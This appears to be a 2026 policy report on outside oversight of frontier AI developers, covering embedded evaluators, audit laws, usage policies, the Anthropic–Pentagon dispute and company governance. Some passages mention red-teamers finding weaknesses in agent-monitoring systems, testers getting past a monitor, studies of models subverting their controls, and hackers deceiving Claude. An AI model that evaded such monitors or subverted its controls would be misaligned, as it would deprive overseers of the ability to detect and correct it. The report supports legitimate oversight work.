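METR ran the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The exercise revealed several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked together on two engagements at OpenAI. One team investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that this team had two days on site at first and six in total after being invited back twice. The team could not question the model involved, and it had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often unreliable.

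In the other engagement, evaluators tested OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they again found new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose on their own authority whether OpenAI had removed anything from it.

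In September, Altman pledged "employee-like access", but negotiations at both OpenAI and Anthropic were harder than their chief executives' promises suggested. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. According to one Reuters source, Anthropic then became more open.

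Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced the agreement with METR. Anthropic also set up three tiers of access. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. Only METR is on the highest tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

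OpenAI announced its four assessors a month later. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which builds tools for analysing how models work internally, is helping OpenAI to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour.

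The table compares the terms. A dash stands where a term is unclear.

| Arrangement | Staff | Length | Access | Redactions | Publication | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, pilot (March) | One | Three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | – | Public account of the exercise | – |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, break-in | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Six days on site | Material on the agents' behaviour; no queries to the model involved | – | Public report in August | – |
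| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring pilot | One from each | Three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Sensitive information; evaluators could not disclose the redactions | Broad summary; full report to OpenAI only | – |
| METR at Anthropic (15 October) | Six | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Anthropic has no veto | METR can dispute redactions in public |
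| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports | Apollo can disclose refusals and explain how they limit its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | – | – | One training run: saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | Confidential information | Findings, after redaction | – |
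| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Report on released models only | Executives, then the Safety and Security Committee, which also receives the unredacted report |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | "Deep access" to models and systems | Confidential information | Lessons as the work proceeds | – |

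METR has the widest access at Anthropic, but its first large report from there showed how little of the evidence may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary. They saw data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. Their main finding, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

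METR could publish that conclusion freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing a method for accelerating AI research could make the danger worse. Still, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. Readers cannot check the result themselves and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is competent and independent.

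### The promise and the terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements give outside evaluators less access than employees have. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more, although Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research can talk only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, the team has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

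Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that evaluators need to interview staff, who can point out what the evaluators have missed. She also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who worried about a test might tell a colleague on Slack and never write a formal report.

The larger gap, according to thezvi, is that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main purpose of embedding outsiders. METR's first study covers a single training run, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that this is less than METR had proposed. A broader study of monitoring depended on agreement about its scope. Mother Jones adds that a company that sets different terms for each assessor has too much influence over what they find.

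OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the list and have a procedure for getting informal remarks confirmed.

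This is a reasonable defence of the programme. Six people with four months, training data and unfinished versions of a model could learn a great deal about whether models work against their developers, and readers are less likely to overrate Apollo's findings because it is free to describe its limits. But the defence does little to show that OpenAI kept Altman's promise to give the access of an employee, since no employee doing comparable work would have to ask permission before talking to most colleagues. The lack of standards does not explain the difference either. Anthropic faced the same lack a month earlier and, according to Clubic, a French technology site, encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed on a longer follow-up with broader access in early 2027, so the next contracts will show whether the November terms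 were a first step.

The critics grew more suspicious when OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had in some way shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety, and he leaves open whether that was justified. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the break-in. He later called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they needed to negotiate at all.

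All three had just lost their jobs, so they are not neutral witnesses, but they had seen the negotiations. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may affect future assessments, because an employee who must decide on the spot whether a fact is safe to share with an evaluator now has a strong reason to keep quiet. If staff are afraid to talk, an embedded evaluator loses much of its advantage over an outside tester. Clear written rules on what employees may share, with protection for those who follow them, would reduce that fear more than a promise of openness.

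### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators. No law obliges the companies to admit any, so they can in effect dismiss an evaluator by no longer inviting it. Payment varies. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR takes no compensation for this work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in six months, so it could probably survive if a developer stopped working with it. Transluce also accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing power, equipment and workspace.

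Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the AI companies. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for the first phase of its work as an evaluator. Clubic reports that the two companies each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Goodfire serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks its role looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but also that OpenAI sees it as more than a neutral examiner.

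David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics argue that METR is too close to Anthropic because both have roots in the same AI safety community. METR answers that it takes no money from the large laboratories, but Sacks's objection also concerns shared beliefs and friendships. METR has publicly found Anthropic's reasoning inadequate, which is some evidence of its independence. A shared outlook could also make an evaluator too alarmed instead of too lenient. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would help with either bias.

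Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners, restrict what they tell the regulator, or ask them to leave. Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for evaluations.

### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

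The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the others under the old one for comparison. Under the new system, they assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers visited some of the factories soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

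Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as they would if auditors had invented them. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Those who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest people.

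The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. (A standard deviation measures how widely the factories' emissions normally vary, so this is a modest drop for the average factory.) Factories probably responded because the regulator could punish extreme violations and honest reports now revealed them. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

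The finding about incentives applies fairly well to AI. If a developer pays its auditor and can replace it, the auditor has a reason to please the developer, even when both consider themselves honest. But the trial tested several changes together, so it does not show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without a central fund, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy.

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, METR and Transluce do not depend on fees from the developers they assess, and nothing suggests that they invent results. But they do depend on developers for access. A developer may grant less access in its next agreement with an evaluator that publishes a harsh report, so the evaluator may soften some of its wording without stating anything false. Only a right of access that the developer can't withdraw would remove that pressure, which would persist even if evaluators were paid from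 a central fund.

Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would also be harder, because there are only a handful of developers and perhaps a dozen capable evaluators, some of whom specialise in a single subject. Repeat checks are more promising. A second team could test the same saved version of a model, or read a fresh random sample of transcripts, without knowing what the first team had found. But this could only show that the two teams disagreed, not which was right, because nobody can measure alignment the way the engineers in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions and compare the reading with a legal limit.

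### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Many evaluators have meanwhile agreed on what they should ask for. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. A developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
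2. Developers should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and have direct contact with the company's board. Developers may redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
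4. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues when their findings are unflattering.
5. Their access should equal that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. It should include candid private conversations with staff.

None of the 2026 arrangements clearly meets all five. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest, but its access excludes the models' architecture, which the letter doesn't exempt. SecureBio lacks editorial control as long as it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture's investment plans with Anthropic are hard to reconcile with the ban on other significant business. Transluce has direct contact with an OpenAI board committee, but it can't publish anything about internal-only models, which is a much wider restriction than a temporary redaction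 for a specific reason.

Some signatories would profit from these conditions, including the chief executive of Transluce and a co-founder of the insurance start-up AIUC. Conditions that would increase demand for their services, such as embedding several organisations, therefore deserve close scrutiny. Their financial interest is less of a reason to doubt the conditions on ownership and payment, which restrict the evaluators themselves. The letter recommends standardising and enforcing such terms, and cites the forum's own AEF-1 standard as an example. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions under which it worked at OpenAI.

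### Laws that require or register auditors

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring audits. From 2028, SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). The audit covers the section of the law under which developers publish a safety framework, which must explain, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

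The law makes outside audits mandatory, so a developer will no longer be able to avoid criticism by refusing to let auditors in. But the developer still hires and pays the auditor, an arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The risk may be smaller here, because there are few developers and their audits will attract attention. It would be smaller still if the state assigned the auditor or paid it from a levy on all developers. As with the White House Accord, the company also writes much of the text that the auditor will judge it against.

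The 2025 draft of California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency, which publishes a register and gives the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Auditors enrol by supplying information and paying a fee, so a place on the register does not certify that they are competent. Enrolment and public reporting make it easier to identify auditors and collect complaints about them. SB 813 has stricter requirements for the auditors that California designates under it.

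A register of auditors and a duty to hire one would work better together than apart. If developers only had to hire an auditor, they could look for the most lenient firm. A register alone might go unused, because no developer would have to hire from it. Auditors would also need a standard for judging models, which neither measure provides.

### What an auditor can conclude without an agreed standard

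Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, an accountant may accept an assurance engagement only if there are suitable criteria, meaning criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The accountant can then give reasonable assurance, which is a positive opinion that a statement is correct in all material respects. After less work, the accountant can give limited assurance, which is a report that nothing they saw suggested otherwise. Without suitable criteria, the accountant can still carry out procedures the client has specified and report the facts, but gives no opinion on what they mean.

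An auditor could give reasonable assurance that OpenAI's staff followed the 30-minute rule, because the rule sets a measurable deadline. It could also report as a fact that its testers got past a monitor four times in fifty attempts. But it could not give reasonable assurance that the monitor is "adequate", because no recognised body has set an acceptable failure rate.

Evaluators can go beyond reporting facts as long as they present their conclusions as expert judgement. METR did so when it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. Such a judgement may be well founded, but other experts can reach a different one from the same evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and the company's were very unsure how to combine them.

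Vague thresholds make disagreement more likely. METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, later concluded from the larger report and the company's policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". The assessments concern different dates, which may partly explain the difference. A threshold that named a measure, a baseline and a number would have left less to interpret, although a company can meet a number without serving the threshold's purpose.

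A cautious evaluator can therefore confirm or refute particular claims, show that a safeguard fails, and explain why it finds an argument weak or strong. It hardly needs an agreed standard to report a failure, since almost anyone would consider a monitor defective if it missed an obvious attack. But there is no agreed standard for certifying safety when the evaluator finds no failures.

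## Contracts with customers, partners and governments

Evaluators and customers both get access to a developer's systems through contracts. Under American and English law, an enforceable contract normally requires consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange for what it gets. A developer that publishes a safety pledge asks for nothing in return, so members of the public generally can't sue for breach of contract if it abandons the pledge. If the developer puts the same promise in a sales agreement, the customer's payment is the consideration, and the customer can sue if the developer breaks the promise.

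The usual remedy for breach is damages, a sum meant to put the customer where it would have been if the developer had kept its promise. Suppose a bank pays $200,000 a year for a model, and the developer promises an outside safety test before each update. The developer skips one, and the bank spends $30,000 on its own test. The bank can probably recover only the $30,000, even if the untested update endangered thousands of other people. If the breach is serious enough, the bank can also end the contract. Courts rarely order a party to do what it promised when money would be an adequate substitute. Commercial terms often cap damages at the fees paid over the previous year.

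The parties can also agree to amend the contract, or one can waive a breach by the other. Outsiders can normally enforce a term only if the parties meant to give them that right, and business contracts often rule this out.

### A banned use and an injured stranger

Suppose a developer's terms forbid customers from letting its model control heavy machinery without human supervision. A logistics company buys access through a cloud reseller and lets the model run a warehouse crane at night. The crane drops a container on a visiting courier, whose injuries cost him $3 million.

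| Party | Under a contract | Without a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can cut off the logistics company and sue it for breach, if the company accepted the developer's terms; otherwise has to act through the reseller | Has few options |
| Cloud reseller | Can suspend the account and sue for its own losses; may owe the developer damages if it failed to pass on the ban | Has few options |
| Courier | Normally has no claim | Can sue the logistics company in tort, and perhaps the developer or reseller |

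The developer's claim for breach is worth little by itself, because the logistics company paid its bills and harm to the developer's reputation is hard to price. The claim is worth more if the courier sues the developer and the logistics company has agreed to cover such claims.

The courier's best option is to sue the logistics company, and the ban helps him prove that the company was warned. In a suit against the developer, the ban helps the courier show that the developer foresaw the danger, but it also helps the developer show that it took a precaution. The courier's case would be stronger if the developer had detected the crane through its monitoring and kept selling. If the logistics company and its insurer can pay only $1 million, he has to win the harder case against the developer to recover the other $2 million.

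### Usage policies

Developers put most such bans in a usage policy, which customers accept along with the terms of service. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits using its models to develop weapons, attack critical infrastructure or break into computer systems. It also requires businesses that use the models to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review the advice and to disclose the use of AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits using its services to develop, buy or use weapons, or to give people tailored legal or medical advice without involving a licensed professional.

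A business that builds an application on a model has to follow the developer's policy and is usually responsible for what its own users do. A company that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service accepts terms from both Anthropic and Amazon. Amazon does not show model developers what Bedrock customers type, so Anthropic depends largely on Amazon to notice violations there.

A developer that serves its model directly can scan requests automatically, refuse some of them and suspend accounts, which is much faster than suing. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, were using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. They had told the model that they were doing legitimate security tests. People willing to lie about that would not have respected a usage policy, and Anthropic could hardly have sued them. It could ban their accounts, but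 by then they had already broken into a few of their targets.

Developers usually write their usage policies alone and can change them unilaterally. OpenAI, for example, dropped a general ban on military use in January 2024. Only large customers have much power to negotiate different terms.

### Licences for open-weight models

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. Meta's licences for its Llama models forbid military use and require users who break the terms to delete the model, but Meta cannot check whether they do. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a military intelligence tool on Llama. Meta called the use unauthorised. Days later, it gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission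 to use Llama for military purposes.

A licence can still restrain a company that has assets and a reputation to lose. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking a condition of a free software licence can infringe copyright, which gives the owner a better chance of a court order to stop the use. AI developers may not get this advantage. Copyright protects human authorship, and model weights may not qualify because a training process computes them. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the violation touches one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Using a model for surveillance in breach of its licence might not meet that test, which would leave the developer with only an ordinary contract claim.

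Some developers barely restrict use. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows any use as long as copies include the licence text.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The best-documented dispute over a usage policy is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the largely undisputed facts.

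American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of Defense was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means to block prohibited uses. While the limits were in force, the department granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

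That autumn, the department discussed putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said it had no interest in either use, so the public argument was about who would have the final say over Claude's uses.

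On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin remarks that this second threat treated the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

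Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February to give up the two clauses, although it could not enforce them. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The Justice Department later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts, and it feared that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth.

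### Two courts and two statutes

Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, which violates the Fifth. Section 3252, the statute before her, concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Lin noted that the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. On 4 March, the day after the designation, a senior official had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also stressed that the department was free to buy AI from whomever it liked.

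Fortune (2026) reports that government lawyers told Lin in July that AI models were too large and opaque for the department to evaluate properly. If so, the department would have the same problem with any supplier's models, including those of companies that accepted its terms.

Anthropic had to challenge the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of a court managing military procurement during an active conflict. The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September.

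According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority did not require a hostile motive and asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required such a motive. The majority also saw no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy, according to the law-firm note *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* on Mondaq.

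| Question | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| What prompted the government? | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Did the skipped procedures matter? | Yes | No, the error was harmless |
| What happened to the designation? | Unlawful, with a permanent injunction | Upheld |

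The different statutes explain much of the disagreement, but not the different accounts of the government's motive. The appeals court based its ruling partly on two reported events. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it declined to answer, and the company had raised objections to a possible military operation. Lin describes what appear to be the same events as much less alarming. In Lin's account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to the operation.

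The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Every developer trains its own models, so by that reasoning almost any of them could be a risk if it had a dispute with the department.

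The exclusion still applies to defence contracts. Mondaq's note says that contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing, while National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the order as an active requirement. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

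### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The excerpts it published allow the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. They forbid using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Department policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the contract fixed the law, regulations and policy as they stood when it signed, so later changes to them would not loosen the contract's restrictions.

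After criticism, OpenAI and the department added a clause in early March that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The clause goes further than a promise to obey the law, since American agencies have often bought data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Because it covers only "intentional" surveillance, it could still allow surveillance that collects Americans' data incidentally.

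OpenAI also kept some technical control. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and involves staff with security clearances, which gives it a better chance of noticing a violation than Anthropic had. According to Lin's order, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo. He was writing about a rival, hours after losing a customer to it. Outsiders cannot determine whether he was right because OpenAI has not published the whole contract.

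### Who should decide on a lawful use

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if it intends no sabotage. The best evidence for this view is a department official's account of an offer Anthropic made in December 2025, under which the department could have obtained an exception to one of the two limits by calling Anthropic in real time. A commander in the middle of an operation has good reason not to want to phone a supplier for permission.

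Anthropic could answer that a supplier knows its product's weaknesses and should be free not to sell it for work the product cannot do safely. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out. Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep a safety commitment if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation.

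The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and perhaps to keep Claude out of weapons systems that subcontractors build, but it does not justify forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude in its unrelated civilian business. The department had other suppliers in February 2026. The argument would be stronger if every leading developer insisted on the same two limits, because the department would then have no alternative supplier and private companies would in effect be setting military policy.

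### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Companies also put governance terms in contracts with each other. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it obtained rights to technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. These terms were meant to give the nonprofit, rather than a commercial partner, control of the most powerful systems.

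The clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The Information reported that the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems were capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. A January 2025 amendment loosened Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power but left the clause in place. The companies then rewrote the clause twice.

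| Date | What AGI would change | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft would have no rights to the AGI system | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 | The same, reportedly with a profit test | OpenAI's board |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's research methods and the exclusive right to host its programming interface | An independent expert panel, after OpenAI declared AGI |
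| April 2026 | Nothing in the announced terms | Nobody |

The panel was a sensible answer to the conflict of interest, because neither company could settle the question alone. But the October agreement had already removed much of the original purpose by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. Under the April amendment, the revenue payments run until 2030 regardless of technological progress, subject to a total cap, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. The panel therefore has no announced role.

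The public was supposed to benefit from the original clause but had no right to enforce it, so Microsoft and OpenAI could remove it as soon as both preferred a simpler deal. OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware are harder to remove this way, because the other parties are public officials.

### Testing agreements with governments

Two government institutes test frontier models by agreement with developers: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST in the United States, and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, when CAISI also said it had renegotiated the first two. The British government has signed memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Microsoft announced an agreement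 with the British institute in May 2026.

The American agreements give CAISI access to major models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can also test models in classified settings. This matters for weapons-related tests because few private evaluators are allowed to handle the secret information needed to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

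Such tests can lead to quick repairs. In 2025, CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

The institutes and the developers have published results, including the two institutes' joint report of November 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of the work remains private, partly for security reasons. CAISI has not published its full agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may veto publication or how long the institute must wait before publishing.

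Neither institute can order a developer to delay a model because of a bad result, and the British memorandum with OpenAI is, by its own terms, voluntary and not legally binding. A developer can release the model despite a warning, and if the institute is not allowed to publish its findings, customers may never learn of the warning.

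## Company ownership, boards and agreements with attorneys general

A government institute can warn a developer about a dangerous model, but someone inside the company usually decides whether to release it. Who that is depends on the company's certificate of incorporation (the founding document it files with a state), its bylaws and its classes of shares. Founders can set these up to restrict later managers, including themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to do this under Delaware law.

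### Four ways to bind later managers

Directors of an ordinary for-profit company may be cautious, but they are supposed to do so for the stockholders' benefit. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled that the directors of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, could not follow a policy that openly aimed not to maximise the company's value for its stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is also a for-profit company, have more freedom. They must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

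Public benefit corporation (PBC) status protects directors who put safety before profit, but does little to make them do so. If directors are informed and have no personal stake in a decision, a court will accept almost any balance between safety and profit that a sensible person could approve. The public cannot sue over that balance.

| Device | What it does | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
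|---|---|---|---|
| PBC status | Makes directors balance a public benefit against profit | Stockholders with 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | The board and a majority of stockholder votes |
| Special share class | Gives its holder votes or vetoes that other shares lack | The holder, in court | Normally nobody without the holder's consent |
| Power to appoint directors | Lets an outside body choose who runs the company | The body itself, by replacing directors | As for the shares that carry the power |
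| Board safety committee | Reviews models and may block a release | The board, and anyone to whom the company has promised the committee's powers | The board, unless it has promised otherwise |

A company can quickly give up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, which Elon Musk had set up as a PBC in Nevada, had done so by May 2024, little more than a year after its founding.

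Appointing directors is the strongest formal power, but it can fail when staff and investors resist. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then controlled the organisation, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted him out left the board.

### What OpenAI promised two states

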